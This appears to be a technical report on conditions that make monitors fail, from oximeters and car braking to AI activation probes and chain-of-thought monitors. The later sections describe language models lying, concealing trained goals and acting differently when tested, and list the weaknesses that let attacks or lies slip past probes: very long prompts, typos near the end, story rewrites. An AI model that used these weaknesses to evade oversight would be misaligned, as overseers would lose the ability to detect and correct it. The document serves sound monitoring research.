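A difference of one point can double the miss rate when readings lie close to the threshold. Suppose a patient's true level is 92 percent, the device flags readings of 94 or less, and the readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the device reads half a point too low on light skin, the average reading is 91.5, and the 11 percent of readings above 94 are misses. If it reads half a point too high on dark skin, the average is 92.5, and the miss rate rises to 23 percent.

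The result also depends on how high or low the device reads across all patients. The table shows the result if the same device reads 2 points lower or higher on every patient, while the difference between skin tones stays at one point.

| Device | Miss rate, light skin | Miss rate, dark skin | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 2 points lower on everyone | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.8 | 3.3 |
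| As described above | 10.6% | 22.7% | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| Reads 2 points higher on everyone | 40.1% | 59.9% | 19.7 | 1.5 |

The EXAKT results show the same pattern, where the model with the most misses had the largest gap and the smallest ratio. Martin and colleagues found that a model's overall bias largely determined its miss and false alarm rates. Models that tended to read low missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms. A hospital could therefore reduce the harm to dark-skinned patients a good deal by choosing a model that reads low, without reducing the difference between skin tones. This would cause more false alarms, and most of the extra ones would be in light-skinned patients.

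Manufacturers judge oximeters by the accuracy root mean square, the RMSE between the reading and the blood result. In the middle row of the table, this is √(0.5² + 2²), or 2.06 points, for both skin tones, although the device misses twice as many cases on dark skin. The bias is the same size in both groups, and random spread accounts for nearly all of the total. In the real data, Martin and colleagues found no consistent relation between skin tone and this measure. They concluded that the measure is insensitive to differences in bias of this size, even when they matter clinically.

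Another reason the measure did not reveal the problem is that about two-thirds of the blood samples showed a true oxygen level above 94 percent. The models read too low when oxygen was high, so the upward shift on dark skin brought those readings closer to the truth. Martin and colleagues therefore reject the simple view that oximeters work worse on dark skin. The readings can be more accurate on dark skin when the patient is well and less accurate when the patient is short of oxygen, so an evaluator has to group them by skin tone and true oxygen level together to find the failure.

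### Occult hypoxaemia in US hospitals

A patient has occult hypoxaemia when their true oxygen level is below 88 percent but the oximeter shows 92 percent or more. Sjoding and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2020, when they compared oximeter readings with blood results from US hospital patients and found it nearly three times as common in Black patients as in White patients. Later studies that Benner and colleagues cite mostly found a smaller difference. In one, the rates were 7.9 percent in Black patients and 2.9 percent in White patients. In another, they were 6.2 and 3.6 percent when each patient had a single measurement. With several measurements per patient, the second study's rates fell to 1.8 and 1.2 percent, but the rate was still about 1.5 times as high in Black patients.

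Benner and colleagues used pooled data from recent studies to test whether the errors of current oximeters are large enough to explain this. The average error was 1.16 points for Black patients and 0.44 for White patients, and the standard deviations were 4.48 and 3.80. If the errors follow a bell curve, then among patients with a reading of 94 percent, the true level is below 88 percent in 14 percent of Black patients and 7 percent of White patients. Over all readings of 92 percent and above, the model predicts 2.1 times the risk for Black patients, compared with 1.84 times in the pooled studies.

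The same figures show roughly how much of the difference comes from bias and how much from spread. If readings for Black patients had the same spread as those for White patients but kept their own average error, the 14 percent would fall to 10 percent. If they instead had the same average error but kept their own spread, it would fall to 11 percent. Bias and spread therefore each account for about half the gap, so subtracting the extra bias from every reading would leave about half of it. The split is rough because the model assumes that the error is the same at every oxygen level, and EXAKT showed that it is not.

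Benner and colleagues attribute the wider spread to the uneven distribution of melanin, which means that a slight movement of the clip sends the light through more or less pigment and changes the reading. Some of the spread may also come from grouping patients by race. People who describe themselves as Black have a wide range of skin tones, and if the bias depends on skin tone, the differences between these people will look like random error within the group. US hospitals record race, and grouping by it was enough to reveal the problem. But race is a substitute for skin tone, and it can't show how the error changes from one skin tone to the next.

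### Pedestrian braking on unlit roads

An automatic emergency brake uses a camera, radar or both to infer that a pedestrian is in the car's path. It then warns the driver and brakes if necessary. Nobody records every pedestrian the system misses on the road, so researchers compare how often cars with and without it hit pedestrians.

Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, made this comparison in two ways. For models on which the system was optional, she compared pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year. She also used quasi-induced exposure, which uses crashes of a type that the system can't affect to estimate how much risk each set of cars encountered. The two methods gave estimated reductions of 25 to 27 percent in pedestrian crashes.

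Cicchino works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that also rates new cars. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), the IIHS announcement of her study, gives the results by condition. They come from the nearly 650 crashes, out of roughly 1,500, that had enough detail about the light, the speed limit and the car's movement.

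| Condition | Change in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | 33% lower |
| Night, without lighting | No difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% lower |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | 34% lower |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | No reduction |
| Car turning | No reduction |

If the system prevents about a third of crashes in good light and none on unlit roads at night, an overall reduction of 27 percent implies that about one crash in six happens on unlit roads at night. Those crashes are much more likely to be fatal. According to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022), more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen on unlit roads at night. A reduction calculated over all crashes therefore gives these roads much less weight than they should have if the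 goal is to prevent deaths.

The figure for unlit roads is also the least certain. One-sixth of 650 is only about 110 crashes, too few to rule out a modest benefit. Many unlit roads are fast rural roads, so the darkness and high-speed groups probably share some crashes, and the table can't show which condition is responsible.

Track tests can separate them, because the testers control the speed. IIHS put eight small sport utility vehicles through its standard pedestrian test in full darkness. Cars that had earned the top rating, "superior", in daylight generally fell to "advanced" with high beams and to "basic" with low beams. The exception was a Volkswagen that relied on radar alone, which does not need light. It scored the same in the dark as in daylight, but its daylight score was the worst of the eight, so it was not a good monitor even though its error barely depended on the light. Adding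 radar to a camera did not reliably help. The two best performers in the dark had both sensors, but three others with both did no better than two cars with cameras alone.

IIHS then began publishing separate night ratings. In the first round, twelve vehicles earned only a basic rating or no credit, and Fortune (2022) reported that eight of them had earned superior or advanced ratings in daylight.

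Later tests found large differences within the night-time group as well. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards a mannequin crossing the road, and varied its clothing and the street lighting. Smith (2025), in *High-Visibility Clothes Are 'Invisible' to Autobrake Systems, Says IIHS*, describes the results. The Honda and the Mazda hit the mannequin in most tests. They slowed down when it wore black, but not when it wore reflective strips. The Mazda slowed much more when the testers added a little lighting, but did much worse when they doubled it. The Subaru hit the mannequin in only one test, when the mannequin wore reflective clothing. One of the researchers suggested that the moving strips had confused the sensors.

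Three cars are too few to say how common this is, but Fakti.bg's *ADAC* describes a similar result in six newer cars tested by ADAC, the German motoring club. ADAC first found the speed at which each car could still stop for a dummy without warning clothing, then changed only the clothing. All six cars stopped for an adult in a simple warning vest, but almost all reacted too late, or not at all, to standard reflective workwear. All six recognised a child in dark clothes, but only one recognised a child with reflective clothing and a school bag. ADAC suspects the software that classifies road users more than the sensors. If it is right, a monitor can fail in a condition that makes the target easier for a person to see, and an evaluator who groups cases only by what is difficult for people would miss that failure.

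AAA, the US motoring club, tested cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years on a closed course. After dark, the cars still failed to detect an adult dummy about 40 percent of the time, according to Streetsblog's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025).

*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a much larger study than Cicchino's, found a smaller overall benefit. PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government, linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. Pedestrian braking reduced frontal injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5 percent, compared with Cicchino's 27 percent. A different mix of lighting is unlikely to explain the gap, because with Cicchino's figures for each lighting condition, nearly three-quarters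 of the crashes would have to have happened on unlit roads at night. The inclusion of cyclists and a wider range of cars may explain part of the gap. An engineer can't tell from the 8.5 percent alone whether the brakes help a little everywhere or a lot in some conditions and not at all in others.

### When temperature or load masks damage

With oximeters and brakes, the condition interferes with detecting something that is there. With engines and bridges, a condition can also change the readings from an undamaged engine or bridge, sometimes by more than damage would.

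Engineers can monitor a bridge by measuring the frequency at which it vibrates. The frequency rises with the square root of the bridge's stiffness and falls with the square root of its mass. A crack reduces the stiffness, so a drop in frequency is a sign of damage. But warm asphalt is softer than cold asphalt, and heavy traffic adds mass, so either can lower the frequency of an undamaged bridge.

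Suppose an undamaged bridge vibrates at 4.16 hertz at −10°C, 4.00 hertz at 10°C and 3.84 hertz at 30°C, and that a crack lowers the frequency by 1.5 percent at any temperature. An engineer who pools a year of readings has to set the alarm threshold just below 3.84 hertz to avoid false alarms every summer.

| Temperature | Sound bridge | Cracked bridge | Alarm below 3.84 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10°C | 4.16 Hz | 4.10 Hz | Does not sound |
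| 10°C | 4.00 Hz | 3.94 Hz | Does not sound |
| 30°C | 3.84 Hz | 3.78 Hz | Sounds |

A crack that opens in December would go unnoticed until the hottest days of the next summer. In December, the cracked bridge still vibrates faster than the undamaged bridge's yearly average. If the engineer compares each reading only with earlier readings at the same temperature, and those readings normally differ by only about 0.01 hertz, the drop of 0.06 hertz is visible immediately.

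Load affects engines in a similar way. Suppose a healthy engine vibrates at 2 millimetres per second when idling and 6 at full load, and a worn bearing increases vibration by 50%. The worn engine then vibrates at 3 when idling, half the level of a healthy engine at full load, and at 9 at full load. An alarm set at 7 will detect the wear at full load but not at idle.

In both examples the sensor measures the vibration correctly, but the alarm infers damage from it without accounting for a condition that affects that inference. To correct for the condition, the engineer needs readings from an undamaged structure over the condition's whole range. If the crack grows during the autumn, for example, the drop it causes will offset part of the rise from the cooling asphalt. An engineer who estimates the effect of temperature from those months will get too small a value and will treat some of the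 damage as normal.

### Surgical video under smoke, blood and motion

Images from operating-room cameras can show many conditions at once. In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results of a public competition in which models outlined each instrument in frames from surgical videos. They used seven of the models and 2,231 frames from ten operations. The score was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the outlines do not overlap.

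The models' performance looked steady in the overall scores. The team then used existing image-quality labels to calculate a score for each condition. In frames where instruments crossed, the median score was 0.34 lower than in the full set, and for one model it was 0.52 lower. Smoke and motion caused smaller but clear drops. Crossing instruments appeared in only 260 frames, about 12 percent of the total, so the models could fail badly there without much effect on the overall score. A surgeon would probably care more about those frames than about most others, because a system that confuses two crossing instruments can't reliably tell which one is touching the patient.

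Reinke and colleagues compared each condition with the full set of frames, which understates the effect of common conditions because most of the full set has them. Blood was visible in 1,765 frames, or 79 percent. If the average score were 0.20 lower with blood than without it, frames with blood would be only 0.04 below the overall average. For reflections, which appeared in 98 percent of frames, the same gap would shrink to less than 0.004. This arithmetic is exact for averages but only approximate for the medians they used. An evaluator can avoid the problem by comparing frames with the condition to frames without it.

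The groups also overlap, because a single frame can contain blood, smoke and a moving instrument. Part of the drop for smoke may therefore come from other things that tend to accompany smoke, such as the movement of the tool burning the tissue. To separate the effects of smoke and motion, an evaluator would have to compare smoky and clear frames with similar amounts of motion. With only ten operations, some combinations of smoke and motion may come from one or two patients.

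Even without grouping by image quality, the method of combining frames affected which model seemed best. For a simpler task in the same competition, Reinke and colleagues ranked ten models by their 5th-percentile score, a measure of their weakest results. They combined scores by frame, by video, by phase of the operation, or by mixtures of these. The model that won under the usual frame-by-frame method lost first place in 80 percent of the alternative rankings. Each method weights the same frames differently, so the choice of method determines how much a short, difficult phase counts relative to hours of routine work. The team also reviewed 46 surgical AI papers from a leading 2023 conference and found that the method of combining results was unclear or missing in 66 percent of them.

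## Which conditions break detectors that read a language model's internal activations?

Activation probes have failed on very long prompts, on kinds of lie absent from their training data, on misspelt text and on text from an unfamiliar source. In several of these failures, the activations still contained enough information for a correct verdict, but the probe combined or weighted them in a way that suited only its training conditions. This differs from an automatic brake that fails on an unlit road partly because its camera receives too little light. Engineers have repaired some of the probe failures by changing the probe or its training data, after test results broken down by group showed where the probe failed.

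### How a probe turns a prompt into a verdict

At each of its layers, a language model represents every token of a text by a long list of numbers, the activations. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, takes the activations from one layer, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

token score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations for one token and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. To find good weights, engineers run the model on prompts they have labelled as attacks or harmless, store the activations, and adjust the weights until attacks score high and harmless prompts score low. They usually measure progress with cross-entropy. To calculate it, they convert the probe's score for each prompt to a probability p that the prompt is an attack, then add −log(p) to the total if it is an attack and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. An attack given a probability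 of 0.9 adds 0.1, while one given 0.01 adds 4.6, so training mostly removes confident mistakes.

Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes in this way on 3,175 prompts, using activations from the model's middle layer. The prompts included 1,928 short attacks but only 41 attacks that developed over several turns. Most of the probes first passed the activations through a small neural network. Because the result depends partly on the random starting weights, the team trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

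The probe scores each token but must give one verdict per prompt, so the team compared several ways to combine the scores.

| Method | Score for the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all token scores |
| Running average | Highest value reached by an average in which the newest token always counts for half |
| Attention | Weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations |
| Maximum | Highest single token score |
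| Rolling attention | Highest attention-weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens |

In the attention method, the probe computes a second number a for each token, and the token's weight is eᵃ divided by the sum of eᵃ over the whole prompt. A token with a large a can therefore count hundreds of times as much as its neighbours. Many of the designs do this several times in parallel with different weights and add the results.

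The team set the threshold at the value that gave the lowest weighted error on validation prompts. Misses had a weight of 5, false alarms on everyday prompts 50, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. The team accepted more false alarms on the cybersecurity questions because those questions are rarer and harder to tell from attacks.

### Input length

A long prompt can dilute the score of a short attack. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that each score 10, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. Suppose also that the attention method gives each attack token about 400 times the weight of an ordinary one.

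| Method | Score in a prompt of 1,000 tokens | Score in a prompt of 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 9.8 | −0.5 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |

The attention method easily detects the attack in the short prompt. In the long prompt, the 899,900 ordinary tokens together outweigh the attack, even though each has very little weight. Using the maximum token score avoids this problem but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and the scores are independent, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens raises a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59 percent of the time.

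Kramár and colleagues tested prompts of about this length, made by surrounding short requests with public program code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Of the 2,147 long attacks they made, they excluded 1,711 because these contained requests that also appeared in the probes' training data. Training on the same requests could have made a probe seem better at handling length than it was. The results fit the pattern in the example.

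| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Rolling attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Rolling attention in training, maximum in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 6.53% | 4.50% |
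| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

The miss rates for short attacks are between 8 and 14 percent, so an evaluator with only short attacks would see little difference between these probes. For long attacks, the miss rates range from 0 to 99 percent. The attention and rolling attention probes learned from the same short prompts, so the large gap between them suggests that averaging over the whole prompt causes the misses. However, averaging can work if the training data includes long prompts, since the attention probe then missed only 1.34 percent of long attacks. Training on long prompts required 22 times the resources because their activations did not fit into the processors' memory.

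Length also affected one of the language models the team used as monitors. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55 percent of long attacks and 11 percent of short ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6 percent of long attacks and 9 percent of short ones.

### How the overall error weights long prompts

The overall error in the last column gives little weight to missed long attacks. The published figures come from averaging the error rates within three classes of test set and then combining the averages:

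overall error = (50 × E + 5 × M + 2 × H) / 57

E is the average false alarm rate on short and long everyday prompts, M is the average miss rate over five sets of attacks, and H is the average false alarm rate on two sets of harmless security questions. For the attention probe, E, M and H are 0.15, 35.9 and 6.7 percent, which gives 3.5 percent. The paper's printed formula appears to weight each of the nine sets separately, but that would give 7.3 percent.

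Long attacks are one of the five sets in M, so a probe that missed every long attack would add only 1.75 percentage points to its overall error. Long harmless prompts are one of only two sets in E, so one extra false alarm per hundred of them raises the overall error as much as 25 extra misses per hundred long attacks.

This explains why the probe that missed no long attacks has a higher overall error (4.50 percent) than the attention probe (3.53 percent). Catching the long attacks lowers its overall error by 1.5 points, but flagging 6.53 percent of long harmless prompts raises it by 2.9. A company might reasonably choose the attention probe if it handles many long harmless prompts and hardly any long attacks, but it should make that choice knowingly, which requires more than the overall error.

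The weights also affect the threshold. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues report results from an earlier stage of the project, when misses had a weight of 1 instead of 5. At that stage, the rolling attention probe's overall error was 0.88 percent, a third of its later value, but its miss rate was higher in every group of attacks.

| Group of attacks | Missed, with misses weighted 1 | Missed, with misses weighted 5 |
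|---|---|---|
| Short | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Long | 9.96% | 3.03% |
| Spread over several turns | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Altered by publicly known evasion methods | 7.67% | 2.41% |
| Rewritten as a story by another model | 69.61% | 42.46% |

With the earlier weights, which counted misses less, the attention probe had a lower overall error of 0.94 percent but missed 92 percent of long attacks. The team changed the weight on misses because the miss rates were so high.

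A probe that works on long prompts can still fail under other conditions, as the right-hand column also shows. Rolling attention missed 3 percent of long attacks but 42 percent of those rewritten as stories. No design was best in every group, so a developer who chooses a probe for its results on long prompts still has to test it on the other kinds of attack.

### The kind of lie

Researchers also use probes to detect lies, meaning statements a model makes but believes to be false. They usually take the model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when it has no reason to lie. In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues assembled Liars' Bench, a public collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. Its lies differ in subject and motive, which gives researchers ready-made groups for testing a probe.

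In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained seven kinds of probe and tested them on four groups of lies told by Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The table gives the AUCs of an ordinary linear probe that reads activations about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. The last column is for an "upper-bound" probe, which the team trained separately on half of each group's cases and tested on the other half.

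| What the model lies about | Linear probe | Upper-bound probe |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about itself, such as whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| The user's gender, which it has learned to keep secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question with a harmful purpose | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The linear probe's average AUC of 0.46, which is close to chance, combines a group where the probe works fairly well with one where it is reliably wrong. In the second group the AUC is 0.13, meaning that the honest answer got the higher "lie" score in 87 percent of pairs. At its default threshold, the probe caught 99 percent of the lies in the first group and none in the second.

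The upper-bound results suggest that the activations do differ between lies and honest answers in all four groups, and that the linear probe had learned the wrong difference. The comparison isn't exact, because the upper-bound probe reads the activations after a follow-up question about deception, whereas the linear probe averages them over the reply itself. The upper-bound probe could also learn features that occur in only one dataset. The choice of layer also mattered. For the multiple-choice lies, the linear probe's AUC was 0.64 at an earlier layer, a weak signal that reversed at a later one.

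Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at lies about knowledge in *The Geometry of Lies*. They report the same reversal in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, where the benchmark's own probe has an AUC of 0.12. When they trained a similar probe on the model's middle layer, it ranked these lies well but still flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold.

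They also found that the wording of a reply can make a detector look better than it is. In this group, 125 of Llama's 139 lies are denials of knowledge, such as "I do not know the answer." A rule that flags every denial has an AUC of 0.916 without using any activations. The team therefore selected the 78 lies and 112 honest answers that consisted of exactly that sentence. A detector can tell these apart only if it responds to something other than the words of the reply.

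Most of the team's detectors failed this test. The team had built them by having the model play dishonest and honest characters and taking the difference between the average activations for the two. With Llama, the three main detectors of this type did no better on the identical replies than randomly chosen directions.

The team then built a detector for whether the model knows the answer to a question. They put 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer into the same template, wrote the same denials into the model's replies, and derived the detector from the difference in activations between the two sets. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly did so on a third, and failed on the fourth. But when Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold to allow false alarms on 1 percent of the honest answers in each dataset, none of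 six detectors caught half of the lies on any model.

### Lies that a model learned in training

Researchers can easily make a model lie by instructing it to, but developers worry more about a model that has acquired a goal in training and conceals it. To test detectors on such lies, researchers train models to behave in some way and deny it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that the reference standard in these tests can be wrong. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it as a reflex. In either case the model is not lying, and a detector is right not to flag the statement.

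The team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reviewed seven families of such test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they denied. The team then trained 13 models of its own, which wrote out their reasoning before answering. One type believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about the user into French, it used feminine forms. The two generations of this type acted on the hidden belief in 60 and 78 percent of new questions where gender was relevant. Some earlier models of this type did worse, and one that should have assumed the user was a woman assumed a man 23 percent of the time.

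Cooney and colleagues compared three detectors on lies that models told under instruction and on lies they had learned in training. The reply probe averages its scores over the model's answer. The follow-up probe reads the activations at the model's yes or no after it is asked whether it just lied. The third detector looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours each answer to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and doesn't use activations directly. The figures are medians of balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

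| Detector | AUC, instructed lies | AUC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The reply probe still scored trained lies higher than honest answers fairly often, but its classifications were hardly better than guessing, so at least part of its failure came from a misplaced threshold. The team had set the threshold to flag 1 percent of the model's answers to ordinary instructions, and scores in the new setting evidently fell in a different range.

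To check whether the training or the subject of the lie caused the failures, the team also gave the original models, without that training, the gender secret as a written instruction. The reply probe and the unrelated questions still did little better than guessing, so the subject was enough to make them fail. The follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its lower accuracy on the trained models.

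Only one of the team's detectors succeeded, a language model that judged the written reasoning. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. But the team had removed every case in which the reasoning did not reveal the belief, so the test favoured this detector and did not cover lies that leave no trace in the reasoning.

Mistakes in setting the threshold can also inflate published results. When Cooney and colleagues repeated a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. The original study reported that its probe caught at least 96 percent of lies with a 1 percent false alarm rate. After the correction, the probe caught 73.2 percent.

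*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on trained lies. The team, at the research organisation FAR.AI, assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 types to train its probes. In nearly all of them, the conversation itself showed which statements were false. The team then tested whether the probes could also detect lies that depend on what the model knows about itself.

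In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but one of them was lying. Without the written reasoning, the transcripts did not show which one. The team's most flexible probe, which combines activations from six layers and many tokens, had an AUC of 0.995. It caught 94 percent of the lies and flagged 3 percent of the honest denials. The team says its probes are also highly effective in the setting where Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective.

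If others confirm this, the earlier failure was a limit of those probes and not of activations in general. The FAR.AI team changed both the training data and the design of the probe, so it isn't clear which change mattered more. Only 5.5 percent of their training transcripts contain written reasoning, and most come from artificial settings, so performance could be lower on lies in real use.

### Typing errors

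Language models usually understand a message with a few typing errors, but their activations can change sharply where the errors occur. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, measured this in three models. When they replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, the activation vector at that token rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average. Ten tokens later, less than 15 percent of this effect remained.

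Many probes read only the last token of the user's message, so an error in the last word affects them most. The team trained a linear probe of this type on Llama 3.1 8B to detect malicious prompts. They then changed an average of 3.3 characters in each test prompt, including one in the last word and often the punctuation at the end. The AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but with the false alarm rate held at 1 percent, the miss rate rose from 2.6 to 14.6 percent.

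The effect also depended on where the errors were. In a second test, the team put a typo in every second word. The table shows the fall, in percentage points, in the share of malicious prompts caught, with false alarms again at 1 percent.

| What the probe uses | Errors mostly near the end | Error in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
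| Equal average over the whole message, after a small neural network | 0.3 | 16.8 |

The probe that was most robust to typing errors near the end of a message was the least robust to errors throughout it. An evaluator who recorded only whether a message contained typing errors would group these two cases together and could choose the wrong probe. Probes that used attention or a maximum over the whole message were more robust to both, losing at most 0.5 points when errors were near the end and about 3.8 when they were throughout.

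For probes that read a single token, the team reduced the loss from 12.0 to 0.6 points by adding a short fixed text after the user's message and reading the activations there, a few tokens beyond the errors. Training the probe on misspelt prompts reduced the loss only to 3.7 points.

These losses come from a stress test, and David and colleagues do not claim that real users make this combination of errors. They cite earlier research that found spelling or grammar errors in more than 40 percent of real inputs, but an error in the middle of a long message would matter much less than one at the end. Some edits may also have changed the meaning. A language model judged that the original and misspelt prompts had the same intent in 94.6 percent of pairs.

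### Unfamiliar datasets

The same probes' performance fell far more on data from unfamiliar sources than on misspelt text. David and colleagues had combined 29 public datasets and at first tested on prompts from the datasets they had trained on. When they held out one dataset at a time for testing and trained on the rest, the AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe's design, and accuracy fell from over 99 percent to between 77 and 81 percent. The results also varied a lot between held-out datasets.

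A random split can't reveal this, because prompts from every dataset appear in both the training and test sets. A probe can then succeed partly by recognising the style of a dataset that contains mostly attacks. Source is therefore worth grouping by, even when it seems to be only a detail of data collection.

Unfamiliar data can cause false alarms instead of misses. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used a probe to choose which of a model's replies an expensive, reliable reviewer should check during training. They set the probe's threshold to catch a chosen share of lies, from 60 to 99 percent, so a less accurate probe would send more truthful replies to the reviewer.

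The probe's AUC exceeded 0.98 for every model on replies from the same dataset as its training examples. With the threshold set to catch 90 percent of lies, it flagged fewer than 3 percent of truthful replies for all models above 1 billion parameters. The team then trained the probe on a different set of lies, in which users or instructions had pressured the model to deceive. Still catching 90 percent of lies, it flagged more than 30 percent of truthful replies for Qwen models, which would give the reviewer over ten times as many truthful replies to check.

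The probe's accuracy also depended on which model wrote the replies used to train it. The team trained a probe on other models' replies and applied it to replies from the model under training. At high hit rates, it flagged more than half of the truthful replies from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. Training the probe on the model's own replies avoided most of these false alarms.

The study's main outcome, the share of replies in which the finished model told a lie that the probe missed, barely revealed the problem. This share was similar whether the probe was trained on the different set of lies or on the familiar data, especially for larger models and high hit rates. Someone who looked only at undetected lies would conclude that the probe worked on unfamiliar data, and would learn about the false alarms only from the cost of reviewing them.

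### Numerical precision

Developers often store a model's weights with 4 bits per number instead of 16 to save memory. This slightly changes every activation, so a probe might classify the same text differently. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the two precisions on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters in their study of training with a lie detector. Neither the probe's AUC nor its false alarm rate changed.

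This is good evidence that lower precision did not make the probe worse overall, but individual verdicts may still have changed. Suppose a probe misses 100 of 1,000 lies at either precision, and 60 of the missed lies are the same. The miss rate is 10 percent both times, but at lower precision the probe misses 40 lies it caught at full precision and catches 40 it had missed. If the 40 new misses all came from long conversations, the change would have created a failure in that group without affecting the total. To detect this, an evaluator has to compare the two verdicts on each case and then group the changed cases by conditions such as conversation length.

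The comparison also used a probe that separated lies from truthful replies almost perfectly. Most scores were probably far from the threshold, so a small change in the activations would not change the verdict. On unfamiliar data, where the scores of lies and truthful replies overlap more, the same change could reverse more verdicts.

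## Which conditions break monitors that read a model's text or test its behaviour?

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning do worst when the reasoning is short or omits something that influenced the answer. Such omissions occur even when the model could not have answered without reasoning first. Tests that count how often a model misbehaves can be inaccurate because the model may act differently when it thinks it is being tested, and it does not always write down that it has noticed.

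### How researchers score a reasoning monitor

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can read this reasoning and judge, for example, whether the first one cheated. Researchers call reasoning "monitorable" if a monitor can work out from it what they want to know. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the reasoning has to contain the relevant information and the monitor has to understand it. A low monitorability score can therefore come from a failure in either model.

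The team, at OpenAI, uses three types of test.

| Type of test | What the monitor has to detect | How the testers know the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether something added to the prompt, such as a hint, influenced the answer | They compare how often the model gives that answer with and without the addition |
| Process | Which steps the model took | The problem has few valid solutions, so a correct answer implies one of them |
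| Outcome property | Whether the output has some property, such as cheating on a coding task | They check the output itself |

Intervention tests have no reference label for a single run, because a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it anyway. Suppose a model picks answer B in 20 of 100 runs without a hint, and in 80 of 100 runs with a hint that points to B. The hint must have caused at least 60 of those 80 answers, but nobody can tell which 60. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, set out how OpenAI's score deals with this. It starts with the smallest share of hinted answers that the hint can have caused:

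R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ and p₀ are the rates of the hinted answer with and without the hint, so R is 0.75 in the example. If the monitor detects the hint's influence in a share D of the hinted answers, its credited hit rate is D/R, up to a maximum of 1. A monitor that flags 48 of the 80 answers has a D of 0.6 and a credited hit rate of 0.8. The full score, called g-mean², also takes false alarms into account:

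g-mean² = credited hit rate × √(S₁ × S₀)

S₁ is the share of runs the monitor correctly leaves unflagged among runs that have the hint but not the hinted answer. S₀ is the share it leaves unflagged among runs without the hint.

Fu and colleagues prove that the credited hit rate is only an upper limit. It assumes that all 48 flags were on the 60 answers that the hint caused. If 20 of the flags were on the other 20 answers, the monitor detected only 28 of the 60, or 47 percent. The true hit rate could be anywhere from 47 to 80 percent, and more runs of the same kind would not narrow the range. The two limits are equal only if the model never gives the answer without the hint.

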